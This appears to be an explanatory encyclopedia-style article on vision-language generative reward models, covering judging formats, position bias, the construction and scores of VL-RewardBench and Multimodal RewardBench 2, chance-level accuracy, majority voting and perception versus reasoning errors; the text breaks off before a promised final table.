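# Vision-language generative reward models and the difficulty of judging multimodal outputs

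## What a vision-language generative reward model is

A vision-language generative reward model, also called a multimodal judge, is an AI model that reads an image, a question about it and one or more candidate answers, then writes a verdict on which answer is better. Developers of image-reading chatbots use these judges in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as widespread, but adds that most existing judges are tuned for a single task and perform poorly on others. The reliability of their verdicts is still an open question. On the deliberately hard cases in *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), large open models of the time scored near or below random guessing.

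The name joins two older ideas, the vision-language model and the reward model.

### How a vision-language model takes in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then computes the next token from the sequence of vectors. An image has to be turned into vectors of the same length, and most VLMs do this with a vision encoder and a small connecting network placed in front of the language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this arrangement.

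The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. An image of 896 × 896 pixels, cut into 14 × 14 patches, yields a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token covers 56 × 56 pixels, so a small object shares its token with its surroundings.

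A connecting network then converts these vectors to the format of word vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA, an early open VLM in which this step was one matrix multiplication, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's output and $H_v$ the visual tokens. After this step in Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embeddings, and the model attends to image and text together.

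LLaVA's developers and the Qwen Team both started with a language model that was already fluent before it received its first image. LLaVA's developers froze a finished vision encoder and a finished language model, and trained only the matrix $W$ on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. Afterwards they adjusted the language model too. The Qwen Team followed the same order on a larger scale, training the connecting network alone on about 67 billion tokens and then every component on about a trillion.

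### Scalar and generative reward models

A reward model scores or ranks answers so that developers can evaluate, select or train other models. It is usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same query, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected" by a human or AI annotator. Comparisons are popular because annotators often find them easier than absolute scores and make them more reliably, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

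The older type of reward model is scalar, meaning that it outputs one number. To build one, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that computes a single score from its final internal state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, gives the standard training formula, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. For a query $x$ (here, image plus question), a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ is

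$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 points about 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices probable, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all pairs. For a pair in which the chosen answer leads by 2 points this penalty is about 0.13; if it trails by 2 points the penalty is about 2.13.

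The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it as a probability that the answer is correct. The formula also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the answer it is compared with, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out. For VLMs, a scalar scorer over image, prompt and response is now standard, according to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which also notes the drawbacks of this approach: annotated multimodal pairs are expensive, and the annotations disagree with one another.

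A generative reward model, or judge, gives its verdict by writing text. In the simplest version, described in *MSRL* (2026), the model receives a prompt containing the task and two answers, and outputs a label, A or B. Developers can train the model by raising the probability of the correct label, or they can prompt a general-purpose vision-language model without extra training. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes a semi-scalar type, which outputs both a written critique and a number.

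A scalar model returns the same number each time, so running it again adds no information. A generative judge can write several different critiques of one answer, and a program can add up their scores. People can also inspect its written reasons. But a generative judge has to produce its text token by token, and its scores are coarse, often just a choice between answers or a whole number from 1 to 10, so it is awkward to use when a developer wants a fine threshold. Writing out reasons also does not guarantee better verdicts. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduced a 4-billion-parameter scalar model that scores all candidate answers in one pass, and reported that it beat larger generative judges on six multimodal benchmarks.

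### A single judging call

In an invented example of the procedure, a photograph shows four rowing boats tied to a jetty and a fifth drifting some way out. The question is how many boats are tied to the jetty. Answer A is "Four." Answer B is "Five wooden rowing boats are tied to the jetty, which suggests a small fishing harbour after the crews have come in for the day." Answer B is far more detailed, but its count is wrong.

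A program assembles the judge's input from the image (as visual tokens), the question, the two answers (labelled A and B) and instructions. The instructions include a rubric, a list of what to weigh. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, quote the common wording, which asks for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. They observe that only accuracy requires the picture. The judge can assess the other four from the text alone, and B might well win on all of them.

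The instructions usually ask the judge to give reasons before its verdict, which is a letter in a fixed format. In a sound run, the judge writes that four boats are tied up and a fifth floats free, that B has counted the drifting boat, and that A is therefore better. It ends with "A". In a bad run, it writes that both answers address the question and that B adds useful context about the harbour, then ends with "B". Both texts may be equally fluent. The program extracts the final letter and discards or stores the rest. If the human label is A, only the sound run counts as correct.

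Zou and colleagues document a real case much like this one, in which the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly stated that the name was not visible, while the other gave a name supposedly written on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when given the question directly, replied that the image did not show the name.

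### Judging formats and position bias

The boats example is pairwise judging, in which the judge compares two answers directly. In pointwise judging it scores each answer alone, for instance from 1 to 5. In ranking it puts several answers in order. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) discuss the trade-offs in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pointwise scores may miss a subtle difference between two good answers, and they shift more than relative verdicts do when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging needs far more computation as the number of candidates grows, because $N$ answers form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, which is 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. It also can't rate a single answer. In any format, the prompt may include a reference solution if one exists.

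All of these formats treat an answer as a whole, whereas a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by reading an angle off a diagram, setting up an equation and solving it. If it misreads the angle but does the rest correctly, a process reward model should give the reading a low score and the algebra a high one. A model that scores only the outcome would just mark the final number wrong.

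A judge that sees two answers together may show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested text judges for this by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of near-equal quality, and then presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, and the models are long out of date. *Judging the Judges* (2026) still lists their remedy, swapping the answers' positions, as the most common one.

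To correct for position bias, a developer runs the judge twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and records a win only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise the result is a tie. For VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues instead run the judge five times with the order drawn at random and take a majority vote. Both procedures cancel the bias, but neither gives the judge knowledge it lacks. If a judge always picks the first answer, swapping produces only ties, and the majority vote under random ordering is random. *JudgeLM* (2023) also objects that judging twice doubles the computation and leaves the model biased, and proposes adding swapped copies of each pair to the training data instead. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. One that always picked the longer answer would pass every swap test, even when that answer gave the wrong number of boats.

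### What developers use judges for

Judges have four main uses, and a wrong verdict does different harm in each. In evaluation, a developer uses a judge to compare two models' answers to many questions and reports the share of wins. Random errors make the comparison less precise, while a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can make the weaker model appear better. In data filtering, the judge decides which answers enter a training set, so a mistake can admit a false description of an image or exclude a true one, and the next model learns from the resulting set.

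Judging errors probably matter most when the judge supplies the reward in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a high reward. If the judge regularly prefers the answer with five boats and a fishing harbour, the model will learn to add boats and harbours, and each round of training will push it further toward errors the judge misses. The last use is selection among samples, also called best-of-$N$, in which a model drafts $N$ answers to one query and the judge keeps one. A wrong verdict here gives the user a poor answer when a better one was available, but it affects only that query.

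### From text judges to MLLM-as-a-Judge

The practice began with text. Zheng and colleagues named it "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023 and checked it against about 3,000 expert votes and about 3,000 crowdsourced ones. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as the raters agreed with each other. They also found that the answers GPT-4 was grading sometimes misled it into misgrading an elementary math problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, a failure that is relevant to multimodal judging.

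Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the method to images in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including captions, charts, mathematics and text in images, and had six VLMs write about 17,000 answers. Six of the paper's authors then scored, compared and ranked the answers, and the team measured how closely eleven VLMs matched their judgments.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4V | Gemini | LLaVA-1.6-34b |
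|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring from 1 to 5 | Correlation with human scores (higher is better) | 0.490 | 0.304 | 0.184 |
| Pairwise, ties included | Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.636 | 0.509 | 0.460 |
| Pairwise, ties left out | Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.648 |
| Ranking | Edit distance from the human order (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.432 | 0.501 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that VLMs judge pairs fairly well but do much worse at scoring and ranking. The table alone cannot establish that, because correlation, accuracy and edit distance are on different scales. Better support comes from a follow-up in which human reviewers agreed with 79.3% of GPT-4V's pairwise verdicts, 69.9% of its scores and 62.1% of its rankings.

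The benchmark also revealed biases that later work has studied. Gemini gave most answers a score of about 4 and rarely gave a 1 or 2. When a ranking prompt contained the sequence "ABCD", LLaVA returned that sequence in 88.2% of its responses. When GPT-4 was used to lengthen answers without changing their meaning, GPT-4V's scores rose by an average of 0.6 points and Gemini's by 0.75. A three-step procedure that asked for more reasoning reduced false statements about the image in the judges' analyses, but on a subset of the data it lowered GPT-4V's pairwise accuracy from 0.806 to 0.728, excluding ties.

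These results cover models that developers have since replaced several times, and they depend on labels from a small group of annotators with a stake in the benchmark. Researchers still use the data. Zou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the benchmark's preference pairs and measured accuracies of 66% and 67%, but they used their own set-up, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024.

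## How judge accuracy is measured and what counts as chance

Judge accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the judge picks the preferred answer, so it depends on both the judge and the pairs. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) lists scores for the same 2024 models on two benchmarks. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 62.4%, about nine points above Claude 3.5 at 53.6%. On Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 71.3%, slightly below Claude 3.5 at 72.1%.

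*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of responses from various VLMs, covering areas such as knowledge, safety and visual question answering. VL-RewardBench is smaller, and most of its pairs were chosen because small models had misjudged them.

### The construction of VL-RewardBench

Li and colleagues began with five existing preference datasets. For general questions about images, they used VLFeedback, where GPT-4V supplied the preferences and people checked a subset of 681 pairs, and WildVision, where visitors to an online demo voted (6,484 samples in English). For hallucination, meaning statements about an image that the image does not support, they used POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. The rejected answers in POVID are good image descriptions with errors added. RLAIF-V uses an AI procedure to label how faithful each answer is, and RLHF-V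 uses human labels.

Li and colleagues then filtered the pairs with four VLMs of about 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted as its decision. Only pairs that all four models decided wrongly were kept, which left 3,785. Li and colleagues used small models because pairs that today's best model gets wrong may soon become easy, and may reflect only that model's quirks. They expected mistakes shared by all four models to reflect a weakness common to VLMs.

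Selecting pairs on which every model disagrees with the label also selects pairs whose label is wrong, so the pairs needed a human check. Three authors examined them, spending about 65 seconds on each. They discarded pairs in which the "better" answer was actually worse or both answers were wrong, pairs that differed only in style, and pairs with poor images or questions that needed specialist knowledge. Two more authors reviewed the rest. This left 932 pairs, about a quarter of the original set: 183 general and 749 on hallucination.

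Li and colleagues built the reasoning pairs differently, using questions from MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MathVerse, which consists of mathematics problems with diagrams. Both provide correct answers but no preference pairs, so GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote answers to the questions. The team paired only answers whose word counts differed by less than 10%, so that length would not reveal the better answer. This produced 1,204 candidate pairs. GPT-4o, with the correct answer in its prompt, drafted a label for each pair. The team then reviewed these drafts and kept 318 pairs, without using a small model to filter them.

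When both answers to a reasoning question were correct, annotators had to prefer the more complete and logical one, and their guidelines allowed them to consult GPT-4o's verdict. GPT-4o later achieved the best score in the reasoning category. Its role in the labelling may have raised that score, but the paper does not report how many pairs had two correct answers.

The total is 1,250 pairs, but *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* and *Rationale Matters* (2026) both report 1,247 in the released version. The difference is too small to affect any comparison.

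To measure how far annotators agreed with one another, Li and colleagues used Cohen's kappa on a sample of 100 pairs. Kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Between pairs of annotators, kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.70. If there were two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.70 would correspond to 85% raw agreement. Two annotators who each made independent mistakes on about 8% of pairs would agree that often. The final labels went through a second review and should be cleaner, but some of the judges' "errors" are probably errors in the labels.

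### The 2024 scores and two ways of averaging them

Li and colleagues tested 16 VLMs, taking the majority of five verdicts per pair. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of these models. Developers have since replaced all 16, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
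| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Molmo-72B | 33.9 | 42.3 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 33.9 |

Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, so the hallucination category makes up 60% of it. The macro average is the unweighted mean of the three category scores, which for GPT-4o is (49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5) / 3 = 62.4. Li and colleagues recommend the macro average because the categories differ so much in size, but it gives one general pair about four times the weight of one hallucination pair. The two measures can rank models differently. Molmo-72B beats GPT-4o-mini on overall accuracy, 44.1% to 41.5%, but loses on the macro average, 43.7% to 44.8%.

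Papers quote several figures for GPT-4o on this benchmark. The abstract gives 65.4%, the results table gives 65.8% overall, and weighting the table's category scores by category size gives 65.6%. The 0.4-point difference between the abstract and the table equals five pairs out of 1,250. The 62.4% figure is lower because it uses a different average.

The old scores are still in use. The leaderboard on the project page, *VLRewardBench* (2025), is dated May 2025. *Learning What Matters* (2026) compares a newly trained judge with the 2024 scores of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, so if such a paper claims to have beaten "proprietary models", those models are from two years earlier.

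Another problem is that some judges were trained on test pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that 326 of the released pairs also occur in RLAIF-V's training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on that data, but they had no lead on the other 921 pairs.

### Why many scores fell below 50%

A judge that guessed at random would average 50% on any set of pairs, however hard, so difficulty alone can't explain a score of 28%. A judge has to prefer the wrong answer systematically to score that low, and the filter selected pairs on which small models did so.

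Qwen2-VL-7B shows the effect most directly because it was one of the four filter models. It had already picked the rejected answer in at least two of three trials on each of the 932 filtered pairs. When Li and colleagues retested it with five votes per pair, it was right on 19.1% of the hallucination pairs and 31.6% of the general ones. The pairs it got right were presumably ones on which its verdict varied from run to run. It scored 51.1% on the reasoning pairs, which had not passed through the filter.

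None of the 16 models scored below 50% on reasoning, but every open model did on general questions, and every open model except Llama-3.2-90B did on hallucination. The filter therefore makes it risky to conclude from these differences that judges are better at reasoning than at visual perception.

Models that weren't used to filter the pairs also did badly on them. On hallucination, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.5% and Mistral's Pixtral-12B scored 25.9%. If the four filter models had made independent, random mistakes, other models would have scored as well on the selected pairs as on the rest. Their low scores are good evidence that VLMs from different developers share some wrong preferences.

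As a control, Li and colleagues also drew random pairs from the same five source datasets without the filter, once in equal numbers per dataset and once in the proportions of VL-RewardBench. The last column below is the mean of the two filtered categories, general and hallucination.

| Model | Random, equal numbers | Random, matched proportions | Filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 95.5 | 95.2 | 61.6 |
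| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 95.3 | 96.0 | 53.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 70.2 | 67.3 | 38.3 |
| Molmo-7B | 59.6 | 62.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.6 | 66.5 | 25.3 |

The matched sample has the same mix of datasets, so the drop comes from the filter rather than the mix. The filter also widens the gap between the two Gemini models, from no more than a point on random pairs to eight points on filtered ones. The 95% figure is not a reliable estimate of a judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because some of the source pairs contain deliberately planted errors and are probably easier to judge than two genuine answers from strong models.

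### What "near chance" means

The project page describes Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-90B, with macro averages of 43.0% and 53.9%, as performing "near chance level", but neither score looks like the result of random guessing. If a judge guesses on $n$ pairs, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, or 1.4 percentage points for 1,250 pairs. The standard error of the macro average is about 1.7 points, because the small general category has a third of the weight. Qwen2-VL-72B is therefore about four standard errors below 50%, and Llama-3.2-90B is a little more than two above it.

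The standard error in the general category is 3.7 points, so GPT-4o's 49.1% and Gemini-1.5-Pro's 50.8% are both consistent with guessing, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two models there.

A score near 50% means the judge was about as accurate as a coin toss on these particular pairs, but its verdicts may not have been random. Suppose a judge reads the image correctly in half of the pairs and always picks the longer but wrong answer in the other half. It scores 50%, yet it will repeat every verdict if a developer runs it again, whereas a coin toss would repeat only about half of them. Used in training, this judge would consistently reward length.

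A judge that scores low on filtered pairs can score higher on others, as the random-pair control shows, so reversing a bad judge's verdicts would not fix it. Reversal would raise Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 19% to 81% on the hallucination pairs but cut it from about two thirds to one third on random pairs.

The chance level depends on the scoring rule. A judge that guesses at random scores 25% if the benchmark counts a pair as correct only when the judge picks the right answer in both orders, and 50% if it counts the two orders as separate verdicts. A judge that always picks the first answer also scores 50% under the second rule.

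### What repeated voting can add

Running a judge several times and taking the majority helps only where the judge is right more often than wrong. If it picks the chosen answer for a given pair with probability $p$, and the $K$ votes are independent ($K$ odd), the majority is right with probability

$$P_K(p) = \sum_{k=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{k} p^k (1-p)^{K-k}.$$

Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the judge has on each item. With five votes, a 60% chance of a correct judgment rises to about 68%, a 40% chance falls to about 32%, and a 50% chance stays at 50%.

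Whether voting helps depends on the judge's chance of being right on each item, so a judge with average accuracy above 50% can still become less accurate with voting. For example, a judge that is always right on 40% of the pairs and has a 30% chance of being right on each of the rest averages 58% with a single vote. With five votes, its chance of being right on each of those harder pairs falls to about 16%, and its average falls to 50%.

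Li and colleagues tested one to nine votes per pair. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed roughly level. Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6 between one vote and five. These losses are plausible because both models usually pick the wrong response on many pairs, though changes this small may partly be noise.

If GPT-4o had an independent 60.3% chance of being right on every pair, seven votes would have raised its accuracy to about 72%, a far larger gain than it showed. Evidently, it was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most pairs. The sampling settings contributed to this. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.2, which restricts each step to the most probable tokens that together hold 20% of the probability, often a single token, so repeated runs differ mainly in the order of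 the answers. Looser settings made little difference for GPT-4o-mini, whose macro average stayed between 43.2% and 47.8% across twelve combinations.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is a more recent benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. In text-to-image generation, the judge compares two pictures made from a description, and in image editing, two altered versions of a picture. Interleaved generation produces sequences of text and images, such as illustrated instructions. Multimodal reasoning covers visual problems whose solutions may include sketches or other intermediate images. Only the reasoning task resembles VL-RewardBench, because the answers in the other three are images or contain them.

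For the three generation tasks, Hu and colleagues also used models to filter the pairs, but by a different rule. Nine VLMs judged each pair in both orders, and the team discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. People had not yet labelled the pairs, so the filter removed pairs whether the models were right or wrong about them. This rule pushes weak judges' accuracy toward 50%, whereas Li and colleagues' rule pushed it below 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 50.9% here, while its predecessor Qwen2-VL-7B macro-averaged 33.9% on VL-RewardBench.

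Three professional annotators then compared the two answers in each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues removed pairs whose ratings were far apart or close to the middle, which left about half. On these, annotators agreed 95.6% of the time, excluding ties. This shows that the labels are clear, but not that people agree this often on arbitrary pairs, because the team had already removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

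Each problem in the reasoning task has a correct answer. The preferred solution had to reach it by reasoning that all three annotators found free of major errors. The rejected solution either gave a wrong answer or reached the correct one by reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
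| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |

Summaries of these scores vary. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) gives a range of 70% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 together, which fits the two models' averages but leaves out Gemini 3 Pro's 79.5% on reasoning. The paper's own specially trained judge averaged 77.0%. Hu and colleagues' abstract rounds Gemini 3 Pro's range to 75–80%, although its lowest task score is 74.4%.

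GPT-4o's near-chance accuracy of 51.9% on reasoning partly reflects a strong bias toward solutions with images. Some pairs set a solution containing images against one in plain text. When annotators preferred the solution with images, GPT-4o agreed in 80% to 82% of cases, but when they preferred the plain text, it agreed in only 18% to 19%. These two effects cancelled out in the average. On pairs of the same format, it scored between 50% and 57%, which is little better than chance.

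Stronger judges also favor solutions with images. GPT-5 was right in 88.2% of the mixed pairs when the better solution contained images and in 38.9% when it did not. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 17.9 percentage points. The paper's figures for GPT-5 conflict on pairs where both solutions are plain text, which are the closest match to ordinary answer judging. Its accuracy is 76% to 80% in the breakdown, depending on the kind of flaw, but 83.8% in a separate comparison with trained reward models.

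Accuracy also depended on whether the two answers came from the same model. In text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different models but 70.4% of pairs from the same model. The top judges in the other generation tasks showed similar gaps. A benchmark that mostly pairs answers from different models will therefore overstate the accuracy of a judge whose job is to choose among several samples from one model.

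Voting still helped little. With nine votes, accuracy rose by about one point for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models (from 71.3% to 72.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro) and did not measurably improve for the Qwen3-VL models.

### Newer judges and other baselines

Results from 2026 include newer models, but on other tasks and often with other chance levels. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VisionQ*, took comparison figures from computer vision papers and asked 21 VLMs which method's output was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The questions have two, three or four options, so guessing would give 32.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 68.6%. To compare this with a two-option test, one can compute how much of the distance between chance $c$ and a perfect score a judge covers:

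$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}.$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chance-corrected accuracy is (68.6 − 32.2) / 67.8, or about 54%, which corresponds to 77% accuracy on a two-option test. That is close to Gemini 3 Pro's average on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but the tasks differ too much for the match to mean much.

The labels in VisionQ come from the papers' authors, who nearly always claimed that their own method won. To check the labels, Vu and colleagues had two people with computer vision backgrounds answer 126 of the questions without knowing the methods. On the 88 questions that both were willing to decide, one agreed with the authors 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%. The best judge therefore scores about as high as an independent person, and part of its gap from 100% reflects debatable labels. On the 47 questions where both people agreed with the authors, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%.

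Vu and colleagues rearranged the options of each question and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the same image in every arrangement only 64.7% of the time. The smallest of the six models in this test, Gemma-4-E4B, did so 20.4% of the time, compared with 13.8% for guessing. Voting across the arrangements lowered accuracy for five of the six models, partly because the rule counted ties as wrong. When the question asked only which output was better, without naming a criterion, the models kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. A high score on this benchmark therefore does not show that a judge applied the criterion in its instructions.

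In image editing, a judge's measured accuracy still depends on the choice of pairs. *GEditBench v2* (2026) reports 87.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 73.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B as judges of edited images. On the editing task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the same models scored 74.9% and 61.7%, about 12 and 11 points lower.

When a judge gives a verdict on a single answer, chance accuracy depends on how often each verdict is correct. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 VLMs on whether an AI agent operating a computer had completed its task. The two outcomes were split 43 to 57, so a judge that always gave the more common verdict would be right 57% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of successes that the judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 100% on one share and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy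 is 50%.

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *KnowVis* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checked generated images against individual questions and matched human annotators in 94.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. Chance agreement therefore works out to about 69%, presumably because most questions had the same answer. This means the 94.5% isn't comparable to a pairwise accuracy for which chance is 50%. A rerun of the same model with the same settings gave 91.7% and a kappa of 0.74, so a gap of two or three points between two judges on such a test may be no larger than the variation between runs of one judge.

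## Why judges misread images

A judge that picks the wrong answer may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly and made a mistake afterwards. Accuracy scores do not distinguish between these errors, but developers need to, because giving the judge a clearer view of the image helps only with misreading.

### Perception errors and reasoning errors

A perception error is a wrong reading of what the image shows, such as the presence, number or colour of objects or the wording of a label. A reasoning error is a wrong step from correct readings. For the photograph with four rowing boats tied at the jetty and a fifth adrift, an answer that counts five tied boats makes a perception error. An answer that counts four, assumes two ropes per boat and gets nine ropes makes a reasoning error.

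Many mistakes are harder to classify as perception or reasoning errors. Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 20 bicycles in May and 40 in June. An answer reads the June bar as 50 and calculates a rise of 150%, when the true rise is 100%. Only the reading is wrong, but the result looks like a calculation error. A benchmark that sorts questions by task would count it as a reasoning error, while one that classifies mistakes by the first wrong step would count it as a perception error. It could even be both if the chart's title stated that sales doubled, because a careful solver would then have noticed that 150% was impossible and looked at the bar again.

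One way to find the cause of a wrong answer is to supply the values as text and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, it had misread the image. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) describes two benchmarks, IsoBench and SpatialEval, that do this on a large scale by posing identical problems in pictures and in words. Models often did better with the words. This suggests that perception is the weaker part, although with text the model also doesn't have to decide which parts of the picture matter.

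Counting falls between the two categories. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) reports two simpler probes of Claude Opus 4.7, which often miscounted one class of shape in a scene. In one, the model counted all the shapes regardless of class, and in the other, it decided whether a single cropped shape belonged to the class. The paper concludes that most of the counting errors did not come from missing or misreading individual shapes, so the model could apparently see each shape and still fail to select and add up the right ones.

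### The error types in VL-RewardBench

While checking the filtered pairs of VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues tagged 895 of them by type of error. Existence errors, in which an answer mentions an absent object or denies a present one, made up 531 of the tags, or 59%. Another 184 were recognition errors, which concern text, positions, scenes and faces. Errors about visual attributes such as colour accounted for 69, counting errors for 60 and all other errors for 51. They did not tag the 318 reasoning pairs this way and treated them as a separate category.

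Li and colleagues then calculated how often GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and Molmo, each in a smaller and a larger version, gave the wrong verdict on each type of pair. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B on 80.9% of the recognition pairs. On the reasoning pairs, the mean error rate was 41.8%. They concluded that judges fail mainly at basic perception and are more reliable at reasoning.

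The tags describe mistakes in the answers, so we can't tell from them what the judge saw. A judge that approves a caption mentioning a dog that isn't in the image may have mistaken something else for a dog, or it may not have checked the caption against the image.

Larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but the improvement was uneven. The error rate on counting pairs fell from 74.1% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to 55.9% with the 72-billion-parameter version, or about eleven fewer wrong verdicts on 60 pairs. Reasoning errors fell by an average of 6.0 percentage points. In the benchmark's results table, they fell 12.3 points from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o and 6.9 points for Qwen2-VL, but rose 1.3 points for Molmo.

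Perception seems to improve more with model size, but the Qwen2-VL comparison exaggerates this. The filtering selected pairs partly because the 7B version got them wrong, and every other model beat it on the hallucination category, regardless of size. Molmo gives a fairer comparison because neither version was used in the filtering, and its error rate on hallucination pairs still fell by 10.5 points from 7B to 72B.

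### Perception or selection

Only the perception pairs had passed the small-model filter, so the gap between 80.9% and 41.8% reflects both the kind of mistake and how the pairs were chosen for the benchmark.

Among the filtered pairs, error rates varied little with the kind of mistake. Qwen2-VL-7B had an error rate of 80.9% both on recognition pairs and on the hallucination category as a whole. GPT-4o-mini's error rate was 67.9% on existence pairs and 65.5% on the whole category. Error rates differed greatly only between filtered and unfiltered pairs.

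Li and colleagues' random control pairs, in matched proportions, allow a better test. The table compares the error rates (%) on these pairs, the filtered pairs (the mean of the general and hallucination categories), and the reasoning pairs.

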